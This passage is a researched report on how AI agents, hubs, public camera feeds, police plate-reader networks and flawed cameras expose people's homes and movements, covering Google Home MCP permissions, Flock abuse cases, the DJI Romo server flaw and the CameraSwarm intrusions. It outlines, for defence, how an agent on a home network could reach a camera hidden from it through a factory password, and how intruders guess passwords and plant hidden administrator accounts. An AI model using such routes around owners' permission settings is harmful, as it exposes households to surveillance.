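Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers work with different hubs, has each device check permissions against an access control list it stores. Each entry identifies a controller, sets its level of access and can limit it to particular functions. The main levels are viewing, operating, managing settings and administering the list. For example, an entry could let a controller read a doorbell's motion sensor but not start its video stream. The device would apply that rule even to a request from inside the home network.

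So far, these lists have probably done little to protect cameras. Matter did not support cameras until version 1.5, released in November 2025. Google's October 2026 release for Android developers supported version 1.4.1 and listed 1.5 as experimental. Many cameras still connect through their maker's cloud service, which has its own access rules.

A Matter camera's access control list identifies the controller, which is usually the hub, and not the agent behind it. When an agent requests video through the hub, the camera receives a request from the hub, just as it does when the owner opens the app, so it can't accept one and refuse the other. The camera could distinguish them only if the agent had its own controller identity, with a narrower entry in the list. Household hubs generally manage these lists in the background, so few owners are likely to set this up.

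When an iPhone app requests access to home data through Apple's HomeKit, the owner accepts or refuses for the whole app, so an app that controls lamps can also reach the cameras in the same home. *Security Implications of Permission Models in Smart-Home Application Frameworks*, by Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, compared HomeKit with SmartThings and two other systems, and described permission models as the dividing line between malicious apps and useful ones. An agent is hard to classify this way because it could be useful in the morning and under an outsider's influence by the afternoon.

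Amazon's Alexa permissions mostly cover which devices Alexa can reach. A device maker publishes a "skill" that lets Alexa control its products, and the owner agrees to link them to Alexa. This agreement doesn't determine what an outside agent could obtain from Alexa.

### The parcel request on two hubs

If the household has linked its doorbell, living-room camera, speaker and robot vacuum to Google Home, it may not need an outside agent to find out about parcels. According to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*, Google's own assistant can recognise a package being dropped off and start a routine in response. Owners can set up such routines by describing them in ordinary language.

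If the owner wants to ask an outside agent about deliveries, they can connect it through Home MCP. The agent needs only one kind of event from one of the four devices. If its access is as broad as Constantin describes, it also gets:

- the doorbell's other events, including visits from friends and neighbours, with the clips
- the living-room camera's recorded events, from which it can summarise what people did there
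- the speaker, through which it can play messages
- the vacuum's controls and activity history
- continued access to all of these after the parcel has arrived, until the owner ends the connection.

Home MCP is available only to Advanced subscribers, whose event video Google stores for 60 days, compared with 30 days on the Standard plan. An agent connected to check for a parcel could therefore look through two months of arrivals and departures. Wired cameras can also store up to ten days of continuous video. If Home MCP gave agents access to that too, one camera could add up to 240 hours of footage.

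Now suppose the owner uses Home Assistant and exposes only what the parcel task needs. Home Assistant connects to Nest doorbells through the same older Google interface as the unofficial connector. That connector's documentation lists events for motion, people and the doorbell's chime, but none for parcels. If the owner exposes only those events, the agent has almost no access it doesn't need, but it can report only that somebody came to the door at ten past two. It needs a picture to tell whether they left a parcel.

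The owner could give the agent the doorbell's video, or limit access further by having the hub check the picture and send the agent only a yes or no. If the owner keeps the default tools, the agent again has much more access than it needs, which could include opening the door in a home with a smart lock.

In this example, Google recognises parcels but gives the agent broad access, while Home Assistant can limit access but receives no parcel event from the doorbell. Many SmartThings developers had a similar problem in 2016, when the platform had no permission as narrow as the one they needed. A hub needs both a specific event, such as a parcel arriving, and a way to grant access to that event alone.

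### Ending an agent's access

An owner can revoke an app's access to the Home APIs through their Google Account, the Google Home app or a web page that lists linked apps. Revoking it through the Google Account cancels the token, which cuts off the app on every phone and in every home. On the page of linked apps, the owner can also remove access to a device type or an individual sensitive device without revoking the rest.

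The owner first has to notice that an agent has too much access. Google's activity log for the Home app has filters for newly linked services, permission changes and data that linked services have accessed. It could help an owner spot an agent that checks the living-room camera every night, if the log records Home MCP requests and identifies the camera.

Revocation is more complicated when one hub connects to another. If a Nest doorbell is linked to Home Assistant and the agent connects there, Google exchanges data only with Home Assistant. Revoking the link at Google would stop the agent from using the doorbell, but it would also disconnect the owner's hub. To remove only the agent, the owner has to delete its token in Home Assistant. Some of these tokens last ten years unless the owner deletes them.

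The set-up instructions can also make access last longer than a task requires. Home Assistant's *Google Nest* tells owners to publish the private Google app that links the two systems, because an app left in testing mode logs them out every seven days. Publishing is sensible for someone who wants a doorbell to keep working, but the seven-day limit would have been useful for an agent that only needs to watch for a parcel this week. Setting up Home MCP also involves publishing an app.

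An owner can delete old footage before connecting an agent to reduce what the agent can find. Google lets owners delete a camera's whole video history, but not individual events or types of event, so removing clips of a child's birthday party means deleting everything else that camera recorded.

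## Public camera feeds and city sensor networks

A household hub's permissions cover only the devices connected to it. If an owner asks an agent why a parcel is late, the agent might also check traffic cameras along the van's route, and that request doesn't go through the hub. A street camera's operator decides who can see its pictures.

Transport agencies publish some camera feeds. Police forces share others, mainly from cameras that read licence plates, with approved users. Many more cameras are open to anyone by mistake, because somebody connected them to the internet without a password.

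### Traffic cameras and their access rules

Transport for London publishes still images from its traffic cameras. Each image shows the location, date and time, and a new one appears at least every three minutes. The images stop while staff are using a camera to manage traffic, which probably keeps many close-ups of crashes off the public feed. Anyone who registers for the agency's open data must accept its terms, and the agency monitors how they use the feeds.

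Alaska's travel information service requires developers to send a key, a code that identifies them, with each request and limits them to ten requests a minute, according to Alaska 511's *API Documentation*. Keys let an operator cut off one user without closing the feed to everyone else. The rate limit mainly protects the servers. Ten requests a minute is 14,400 a day, and a single request returns the whole list of cameras, so the limit slows a program down but doesn't confine it to a few places.

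Some agencies review requests before releasing data. Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT) offers its data free to the public, companies, researchers and the media, but camera streams also require a video licence, according to its *Request Access to Transportation-Related Data Feeds*. New York State's transport department (NYSDOT) considers requests case by case and requires developers to disclose what they plan to build and who else will receive the data. An agent could submit such a request, but the agency would then have a named applicant it could hold to a stated purpose.

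Terms of use restrict what people may do with camera images after an agency releases them. National Highways' *Standard terms and conditions*, which cover cameras on England's main roads, allow free copying for private study and non-commercial research but require a licence to circulate the images within an organisation or pass them to others. These terms give the agency grounds to act against a company that resells its images, but they can't stop an AI agent from saving one.

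Operators can also reduce what the feed contains. A low-resolution picture can show a queue of cars without showing their plates or the drivers' faces. A delay of several minutes makes it hard to follow a car as it moves, but an agent can still reconstruct the journey afterwards. If the operator keeps no archive, people can search past pictures only if they saved them as they appeared, which an agent can easily do all day. Low resolution protects better against a persistent agent because every picture lacks the same detail.

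### How separate views add up

One picture of a street reveals little about the people in it. *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia et al., 2026), which proposes a system for controlling access to city sensors, distinguishes between a momentary view, records that build up at one place, and records linked across several places. Over a few weeks, a camera on one corner could show when somebody leaves for work. Linked cameras could also show where they go. Blurring faces doesn't reliably prevent this, because people can often be recognised by their gait, body shape, clothing or the pattern of when and where they appear.

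US courts disagree about whether this accumulation changes a driver's rights. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes two recent rulings on plate readers made by Flock Safety, whose cameras log passing vehicles in records that police can search. In the first, an Oklahoma deputy looked up a car without a warrant, apparently only because it had a California plate. The search returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings across several states. In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill granted the driver's motion to suppress the search.

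A month later in Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis rejected Hill's reasoning and allowed similar evidence. Lewis wrote that the database provides "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" on a public road. In January, another federal court had upheld the plate-reader programme in Norfolk, Virginia. *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* (Parsi, 2026) criticises that ruling. Each record is only a snapshot, as Lewis says, but fifty together make a fairly detailed travel history. The Oklahoma deputy obtained this history from an ordinary database search, without an AI agent.

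Open traffic cameras would give a much sparser record. Suppose a camera covers 100 metres of road and publishes a picture every three minutes. A car travelling at 20 miles an hour crosses the view in about 11 seconds, so it has roughly a 6 per cent chance of appearing in a picture. If a commuter passes ten such cameras on each of 20 mornings a month, the car would appear in about a dozen pictures. Somebody would have to save all the images and find the car in them, and low resolution might make it unrecognisable. Software can save the images and do much of the searching, so the tedium offers less protection than it used to.

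Some networks can also search for people on foot. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, police have used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people who match a description, such as "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Searches for people typically cover a smaller area than license plate searches, which can span many states. The searches for people rely on image recognition, and an officer still chooses what to look for.

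### Plate-reader networks and their search logs

Flock told The Washington Post that it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and that they record 20 billion plate scans a month. According to the Post's investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network* (2026), each police agency decides which officers receive a login and whether to share its data with other agencies. Those officers can search for a plate number without a warrant, and the system logs each search.

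The Post found that authorities had accused or charged at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system featured in 46 cases and competing products in the rest. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, lists 197 incidents, but it also includes wrongful stops and other errors. The institute is suing over plate readers in two cities, so it has an interest in finding such cases, though it links each entry to a source.

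In one case from the Post's investigation, a police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. The searches for the woman's car went on for about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. He told her in a text message that he was using Flock, and she later discovered the number of searches on a website that publishes police logs. Police arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before trial.

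Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, cites investigators' use of the company's audit logs in this case as evidence that the safeguards work. Flock Safety argues more generally that its system makes abuse easier to detect and prosecute. The logs provided good evidence, but they didn't block any of the 600 searches. They also depend on someone reading them. In Florida, according to the Institute for Justice, reporters rather than supervisors noticed an unusual pattern in audit data that exposed a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

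Reviewers can learn little from many log entries. The institute obtained records of 230,000 searches in Norfolk and found that officers had entered only "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la". Have I Been Flocked, the site that publishes the logs, quotes a police reply in its post *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The reply states that network audit logs have omitted officers' names and plate numbers since 11 December 2025, and cites officer safety and active investigations. Without plate numbers, a woman in the Georgia victim's position could no longer find her own car in those logs.

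Access can also be too broad without misconduct by any officer. In Mountain View, California, the police chief or a deputy was supposed to approve every outside agency that searched the city's data. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that Flock had turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's knowledge. Several federal agencies used the setting to access data from the city's first camera between August and November 2024. Flock kept no records for that period, so it can't determine whether the searches returned any plate information.

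A separate statewide setting opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the department had not approved. More than 250 agencies used it to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees police in a nearby city. Mountain View's police found both problems in their own audit. The chief switched off all the cameras in February 2026 and told residents in a letter, quoted by The Record, that he "personally no longer ha[d] confidence" in the vendor. The city council ended the contract that month.

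This is overprivilege on the scale of a city. The outside agencies had valid accounts, and the system answered their queries as configured. An AI agent working for one of those agencies would have received the same answers without bypassing any controls.

In August 2026, Flock announced that it would make several optional controls mandatory for police by 1 January 2027. An audit tool will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until their agency reviews them, and officers will have to enter a case code before each search. Agencies will be able to choose which types of offence outsiders may search their data for. Flock is also cutting its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, except for evidence in a case. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the shorter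 period could be "a step in the right direction" but considered the other measures inadequate. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice objected that police would still decide whom to search for, a decision Frommer wants judges to make.

Shorter retention would help most in a case like the Oklahoma deputy's, where one search uncovered a month of travel. At the same rate, a seven-day limit would have reduced the result from more than fifty sightings to about a dozen. It would have done little to stop the Georgia chief, who sometimes searched dozens of times a week. Anyone who searches at least weekly and saves the results can keep a continuous record, and an agent can keep doing this long after a person might lose interest.

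The case code and the lockout address repeated searching more directly because they can block a request. A code proves only that a case exists, unless the system or a supervisor also checks that the car is connected to the case. The lockout depends on knowing what normal use looks like. If officers start delegating routine searches to AI agents, hundreds of searches a day may become normal, and a high count will be a weaker warning sign.

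### An AI tool that searches the network

Flock has also been testing an AI search tool called OS Investigate, which takes requests in ordinary language. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises an investigation by WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed the interface from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The tool can combine plate scans with case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. An officer can enter a plate and ask which vehicles were seen near it. Officers can also search without a suspect, looking for vehicles by how they moved, for example to find likely witnesses.

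The reporters could not use the tool, and the files did not include the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. Their evidence therefore shows what Flock designed the tool to do but not how accurate it is or which requests it refuses. Gizmodo reported in August 2026 that only a small group of police agencies was testing it. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* adds that the interface warns officers about possible mistakes.

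OS Investigate is the closest of these examples to an AI agent on a camera network, although it is unclear from the accounts whether it plans and runs further searches by itself. Even without that ability, police could use it to search before they have anyone to suspect, and a case code is a poor fit for such a search. The ACLU had already objected to older Flock features that find vehicles often seen together or alert police to cars detected in several states, because they use the network "to generate suspicion" rather than to follow it up.

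### Cameras left open by mistake

In May 2026, the company Mysterium VPN used an existing index of internet-connected devices to count cameras and video recorders that anyone online could reach. It found more than three million. Of these, 21,786 were streaming live video without a login (Paganini, 2026, *21,786 Home Cameras, No Password, No Warning*). That is less than 1%, but the count leaves out cameras with a factory or easily guessed password. Japan and the United States had more than a third of the open feeds. Mysterium VPN attributes Japan's high number to the customers of a handful of broadband providers.

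An earlier count by the security company Bitsight found more than 40,000 open cameras, with the most in the United States, followed by Japan. 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet* reports that they included cameras in hospitals, on public transport and in bird feeders. The two companies may have covered different devices and defined an open camera differently, so their figures don't show that exposure has halved. Both also sell security products, which gives them a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. Still, the two counts are of a similar order of magnitude. Bitsight notes that anyone who knows the address of one of these cameras can usually watch it in a web browser.

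City cameras can be exposed in the same way. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can turn and zoom to follow people, were streaming to the open internet. A reporter at a junction in Bakersfield, California, watched himself live on his phone while colleagues watched from hundreds of miles away. They viewed the feeds by hand, without an AI agent.

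The controls on published feeds, such as registration and terms of use, don't apply to a camera exposed by mistake, and its owner may never learn who watched. An agent that comes across one doesn't need to break in, so only limits in the agent's own software could stop it from viewing the feed. The dependable remedy is for the owner or maker to close the feed and fix the security flaws that let intruders take over password-protected cameras.

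### What open feeds are good for

Publishing traffic images has clear benefits. Transport for London suggests that delivery firms use them to plan routes and that radio stations add them to traffic pages. The BBC already shows them on its website. Alaska offers its cameras alongside data on road conditions and wildfires, which can help drivers decide whether to set out. Open access also lets journalists and researchers check conditions without relying on an agency's account.

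Most of these uses don't require identifying anyone. A driver needs to see the snow on the road, and a delivery firm needs to see the queue. Low-resolution stills serve both reasonably well, so there is a strong case for publishing them. Continuous, detailed video is harder to justify. Pedestrians can avoid it only by taking another street, and *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) notes that some street cameras stream them online in real time, often without their consent.

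The argument for plate readers is different because their purpose is to identify vehicles. Tokson (2026) notes in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that defenders cite studies suggesting the cameras can reduce car theft. Even Mountain View credited its cameras with helping to investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping. Still, more than 80 US cities have cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts. Low resolution would make these cameras useless, so any protection has to come from limits on who can search, for what and how far back.

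Researchers may be able to count people or measure traffic without full access to camera footage. *E-CHUM* (2025) proposes studying how people move through cities with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of ordinary pictures. CityOS would keep ordinary cameras but restrict what programs can take from them. A program that warns pedestrians about an approaching car could use raw video at the junction but couldn't keep it or send it elsewhere. A program that counts pedestrians over time would receive only totals, with enough random variation added to hide any one person's contribution. To measure journeys across the city, the system would collect encrypted reports from volunteers' phones and release only combined results.

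Cavicchioli and colleagues built a prototype and five applications, including pedestrian alerts and parking forecasts. Their design would stop an ordinary application, or an agent using one, from piecing together a person's movements from camera footage. But they assume that each camera site's operator can be trusted and that attackers can't watch a large share of the sites for long. They also exclude broad government surveillance from the threats they consider, so the design offers little protection against a police force entitled to search the whole network.

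## Security flaws in cameras and other connected devices

Strangers can get into a password-protected camera if the password is easy to guess or the software that checks it has a flaw. Hub settings and consent screens don't prevent this, because the intruder never goes through them. The device responds the same way whether the intruder is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

These weaknesses also matter for an agent that the owner chose to install. An agent running on a home laptop may share a network with the household's cameras. If the living-room camera still has its factory password, the agent could connect to it directly, even if the owner has hidden that camera from the agent in the hub.

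### How takeovers happen

Guessing passwords is the simplest way to break into a connected device. In 2016, malware called Mirai spread through cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory usernames and passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic, not to watch the footage. An attack of this kind on the internet infrastructure company Dyn caused widespread outages that year (Fortune, 2019).

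Other intruders want the footage itself. In late 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people accused of hacking more than 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. According to The Independent's *South Korea police say 120,000 home cameras hacked for ‘sexploitation’ recordings*, the suspects exploited weaknesses such as simple passwords. One allegedly broke into 63,000 cameras and sold 545 videos. The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025) reports that Iranian-backed groups have also tried to spy on Israel through private security cameras, and that Israeli authorities told residents to change their passwords and install updates.

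Some devices poorly implement authentication, the step that establishes who is connecting, and a strong password does not protect a device if an intruder can bypass that step. Certain cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua, for example, accepted claims in a login request without verifying them, so an intruder could gain administrator access without knowing any password. Dahua released a fix in October 2021.

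The weak point can also be the maker's cloud service. Many home cameras keep a connection open to the maker's server, and the owner's phone gets the video through that server. The server has to check who is connecting, and then whether the device they want belongs to them. The second check is called authorization. If the maker leaves it out, anyone with an ordinary account can reach other customers' devices, and a stronger password won't prevent this.

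Known flaws also go unfixed for years. In March 2024, attackers scanned web cameras and video recorders in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for old flaws and weak factory passwords. In December, the FBI warned that vendors had still not dealt with many of the flaws. The attackers also searched for one of the Dahua login flaws, which Dahua had patched more than two years before the scan, so they were looking for cameras whose owners had never installed the update.

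### The DJI Romo case

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The vacuum, a Romo made by the drone company DJI, had a camera and a microphone. Azdoufal works on AI strategy for a holiday-rental company and is not a security professional. He used Claude Code to work out how DJI's phone app communicates with the company's servers, then built his own app, which logged in with the access token for his vacuum. According to Fortune (2026), DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

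Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the token gave access to live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data. The machines' internet addresses also revealed their approximate locations. Azdoufal did not exploit the access and took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site.

He demonstrated the flaw to a reporter there on 10 February, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reposts the resulting article. Within nine minutes, his laptop had catalogued 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Every three seconds, each vacuum sent data on which rooms it was cleaning and what obstacles it had met. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total was more than 10,000 devices.

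The reporter wondered whether the AI agent had invented the robots, and asked a colleague, who was reviewing a Romo, for the machine's serial number. Azdoufal, in Barcelona, could see that this Romo was cleaning the living room and had 80 per cent of its battery left. Minutes later, he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

The reporter did not see video from any stranger's home. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked users from remotely driving other people's machines or accessing their cameras and microphones. Azdoufal opened his own vacuum's camera without entering its security PIN, and said he had earlier tested remote viewing with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, a technology executive in France, said a limited version of the app had let him watch his own Romo's camera before he paired the device. The evidence is therefore strongest for the floor plans and status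 data. The evidence for access to live video from thousands of homes consists of Azdoufal's account and DJI's admission that such access was possible.

The AI agent played a fairly modest part. It helped Azdoufal understand a private protocol, which is slow work for someone without the training. It did not bypass any security measure, because the token was genuine and the server accepted it. A patient programmer could have come across the same flaw without an agent.

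### Why encryption did not protect the vacuums

DJI replied that the Romo had always connected to the company's servers using TLS, the standard encryption for data travelling across the internet. This appears to be true, and it would have stopped someone on the same Wi-Fi network from reading the vacuum's messages. But TLS protects data only while it travels between the vacuum and the server, and the fault was at the server's end.

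The Romo used MQTT, a common messaging standard for connected devices. Each device sends its messages to a central server, called the broker, which sorts them into topics. An app subscribes to the topics it needs. The broker should check which topics each account may read, but according to DroneXL (2026), DJI's did not, so any logged-in app could receive messages from every device on the network. TLS encrypted the data in transit, but Azdoufal's laptop decrypted other people's data the same way it would have decrypted his own.

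Per-device authorization would have closed this gap. With it, the server keeps a record of which vacuums belong to which account and checks every request against that record. Azdoufal's token would have given him access only to his own vacuum.

The check has to cover reading data as well as controlling devices. Beardsley (2026), in *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL*, describes a similar failure at Meari, whose camera technology other brands sell under their own names. Meari's broker restricted which messages an account could send but not which it could receive, so any customer could collect alerts from other people's devices, with links to camera images. Azdoufal found this flaw too. Beardsley's company, runZero, helped report it to Meari in March 2026 and made it public two months later.

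Even with a correct authorization check, anyone who stole a Romo owner's token could still have accessed that owner's vacuum. The missing PIN check would still have mattered, because an owner might reasonably give an agent the token to start the cleaning, withhold the PIN, and assume that the agent can't use the camera. Authorization checks between customers also don't restrict the maker's own staff. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, told The Verge that keeping the data on a server in the United States does not prevent DJI employees elsewhere from reading it.

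### Where DJI and the press disagree

DJI says it found the flaw in an internal review in late January and fixed it with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal doubts the company found it by itself. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* adds that two independent researchers later reported the same flaw through the company's reward programme. Neither side has published anything that settles who found the flaw first.

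A DJI spokesperson wrongly told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue the previous week. About half an hour later, the reporter watched thousands of vacuums appear on Azdoufal's screen. DJI then acknowledged that the first update had not reached all of its servers. By the next morning, Azdoufal's app could no longer reach any vacuum, including his own.

They also differ over how much harm the flaw did. DJI called access to live video a "theoretical potential" and said that actual cases were "extremely rare" and nearly all involved researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". These statements rest on DJI's own investigation and cover only video. They leave out the floor plan of the colleague's home and the status messages from thousands of other households that reached Azdoufal's laptop during the demonstration.

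On 17 February, DroneXL reported that at least one other vulnerability was still unfixed. The Verge had agreed not to describe the most serious one while DJI worked on it. DJI later said it had fully resolved "the issue", but this referred to the server flaw and doesn't show when the company fixed the others.

### Operation CameraSwarm

The Romo flaw came from a single mistake on the maker's server. A few months later, an intruder reached twice as many devices, mostly by guessing passwords. Hunt.io's *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026) reconstructs the campaign from 2,616 files that the intruder accidentally left open to the internet. Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, the intruder broke into at least 14,530 devices that used Dahua's technology.

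| How the operator got in | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the password | 12,324 | 85% |
| Bypassing the login check | 1,923 | 13% |
| Going through Dahua's cloud relay | 283 | 2% |

SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* places all 14,000 cameras in two countries. In its own account, Hunt.io says only that the compromised cameras it could locate were concentrated in those countries, and it adds that the largest single batch of guessed passwords came from Mexican and Vietnamese internet providers.

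Most guesses failed. In three attempts on one evening against the same list of about 55,000 addresses, the success rates were zero, 0.044 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Even the best attempt would have yielded only about 200 cameras, but the software could easily move on to another list. The cameras locked out anyone who guessed wrong five times, and the software then stopped trying them. A lockout works well against thousands of guesses at one camera, but less well when an attacker makes only a few guesses at each of a million cameras.

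Some of the guessed passwords were not factory defaults. One appeared on eleven devices, and Hunt.io suspects that a single installer had used it for many clients, who may well have believed their password was private.

Dahua had patched the login bypass in October 2021, but it still worked on 1,923 cameras almost five years later. The operator added a hidden administrator account to each one. That account survives a password change and, on most models, a factory reset, so the operator would still have access after an owner followed the usual advice. Hunt.io tells owners to delete any accounts they don't recognise from the camera's list and replace every password stored on the device. They also need to update the firmware, the software built into the camera, because the operator had generated recovery codes that could restore access later.

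Dahua's cloud relay lets an app reach a camera behind a home router. The relay accepted the camera's serial number and a credential that every Dahua app shares, so it checked that the app was genuine but not who was using it. Dahua pointed out to Hunt.io that reaching a camera this way does not give control of it, which still takes a password or another flaw. But according to a comment in the operator's code, 89.4 per cent of the devices that responded required no login.

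The operation needed only ordinary automation, and Hunt.io reports no AI agent in it. Hunt.io describes one person who assembled tools written by at least six other developers and rewrote parts of them over time. It mentions AI-generated malware when discussing an unrelated campaign, so it would probably have reported similar signs here, though the files can't rule out that the operator asked a chatbot for help.

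### Which control stops which failure

Giving every device its own random password would have prevented most of the CameraSwarm takeovers. The maker can print this password on the device or instead require the owner to set one before the camera starts working. Owners may still choose a weak password or reuse the one from their last camera. Even a strong password does not protect against a flaw that bypasses the login or a server that does not check who owns the camera.

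Checking authorization on every request would have stopped the Romo and Meari failures, but it relies on the maker's own administrator accounts being secure. Administrators need access to many customers' devices, so limiting each customer to their own cameras doesn't restrict administrator accounts. In 2021, intruders got into Verkada, a California security camera company. According to The Star, the breach covered about 150,000 cameras inside places such as hospitals and schools, and Verkada later agreed to pay nearly $3 million in penalties.

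Updates fix flaws in the device's own software. A signed update carries a digital signature that the device checks before installing it, which prevents an intruder from supplying a doctored version. Signing doesn't ensure that updates get written or installed, though automatic installation solves the second problem. A flaw on a central server can be easier to fix. DJI could repair the Romo flaw for everyone within days, without any action by owners, while the Dahua patch had to reach each camera separately and thousands never got it.

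Putting cameras and vacuums on a separate network limits what an intruder can do after taking one over. Many home routers offer a guest network that can be used for this. A hijacked vacuum on it can't easily reach the family's laptops, and an agent on a laptop can't easily reach the cameras except through the hub, which makes the hub's permissions harder to bypass. The hub still needs a route to the devices, and the router has to allow only that route. The public advisory for a flaw in apps based on Meari's software listed no patch. The security company SentinelOne recommended isolating the cameras and turning off their cloud features where possible.

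Putting the vacuum on a separate network would not have protected Romo owners, because the data left through its normal connection to DJI. Restricting its outgoing connections would not have helped either. A router that lets the vacuum contact only DJI's servers would stop malware on it from sending recordings elsewhere, but would still have allowed the connection that exposed the floor plans. Such a rule is also hard to maintain when a manufacturer uses many servers. Hunt.io warns that, for this reason, blocking addresses does not reliably prevent misuse of Dahua's relay, and recommends turning the relay off unless the owner needs it.

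Cutting the internet connection is more dependable. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* reports that the Romo 2, announced in September 2026, has a Local Data Mode that does this. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists the mode as "coming soon" and describes it slightly differently, saying it processes everything on the vacuum without uploading video or maps. Either version would keep footage off DJI's servers, but neither the owner nor a cloud-based agent could check on the house remotely.

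End-to-end encryption lets an owner watch a camera remotely without trusting the server with the video. The camera encrypts the video with a key that only the owner's devices hold, and the server passes along data it can't decrypt. If the Romo's video had worked this way, a missing authorization check would have given Azdoufal only scrambled data. DJI now tells customers that end-to-end encryption protects their data, although its statement about the February flaw mentioned only TLS.

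Encrypting video makes it harder for an agent to help the camera's owner. A cloud service can't recognise a parcel in video that it can't decrypt, so the recognition has to happen on the camera or on a computer in the house. If the owner gives an agent the key, the agent can see everything the key unlocks. Encrypting the video may also leave other data readable, such as the times of motion alerts.

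### What product law requires

Owners can do little about the code on a maker's server, so governments have begun to set rules for manufacturers. Many of these rules draw on EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer products. The standard's current text, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), covers smart cameras, speakers, baby monitors and hubs. Manufacturers can adopt the standard voluntarily, according to *Consumer IoT* by Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI).

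| Rules | In force | Main duties of a device maker |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary | No shared default passwords, a way to report flaws, secure updates, encrypted communication |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | No shared or easily guessed default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a published minimum period for security updates |
| EU Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity rules | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments in internet-connected radio products |
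| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | A warning to authorities within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited flaw or severe incident |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design and default settings, protection against unauthorised access, handling of flaws during a support period |

The UK regime under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 turned three of the standard's ideas into law. Its password rule targets the weakness that Mirai exploited, but it lets makers leave the choice of password to the user, so the installer who gave eleven cameras the same password could still do that. The update rule requires a maker to state how long it will provide updates, but the maker may choose a short period. The regime also does not require a maker's cloud service to check who owns which device.

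A server flaw exposed owners of DJI's Romo vacuum even though the product had passed several security assessments. In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified it to EN 303 645, and TÜV Rheinland certified it under EN 18031, the standard that supports the EU's radio equipment rules. UL Solutions also gave it its highest security rating, which DJI says involved rigorous penetration testing. The flaw came to light a few months later. DJI says the EN 303 645 certificate confirms, among other things, that the vacuum has no default password and installs updates securely, but the flaw involved neither. The standard applies to devices and "their interactions with associated services", so a secure device could still depend on a badly configured server.

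TÜV SÜD has since tested the Romo P2, a newer model, and found no flaws of medium severity or above. In its summary, DJI says the test covered the vacuum and its app but doesn't mention the servers.

The Cyber Resilience Act should do better on this point. It counts a maker's cloud software as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and the Romo's broker would probably qualify. The European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 explains this and other parts of the Act with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to TechInformed. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding but that regulators will probably follow it. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess their products against the Act's requirements, affix the CE mark and keep the technical documents for at least ten years, according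 to the law firm Matheson. The Act requires protection against unauthorised access in general terms, so a lot will depend on whether assessors test the cloud service with two separate accounts, because a test with one could not have revealed the Romo flaw.

For now, only the reporting duties apply. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that they began on 11 September 2026. They cover products already on sale, including those their makers no longer support. But products sold before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the other requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them after that date, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If intruders are exploiting a flaw in a camera bought this year, the Act may therefore require the maker to tell the authorities but not to fix the flaw. Makers also don't have to search their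 older products for flaws they haven't heard about.

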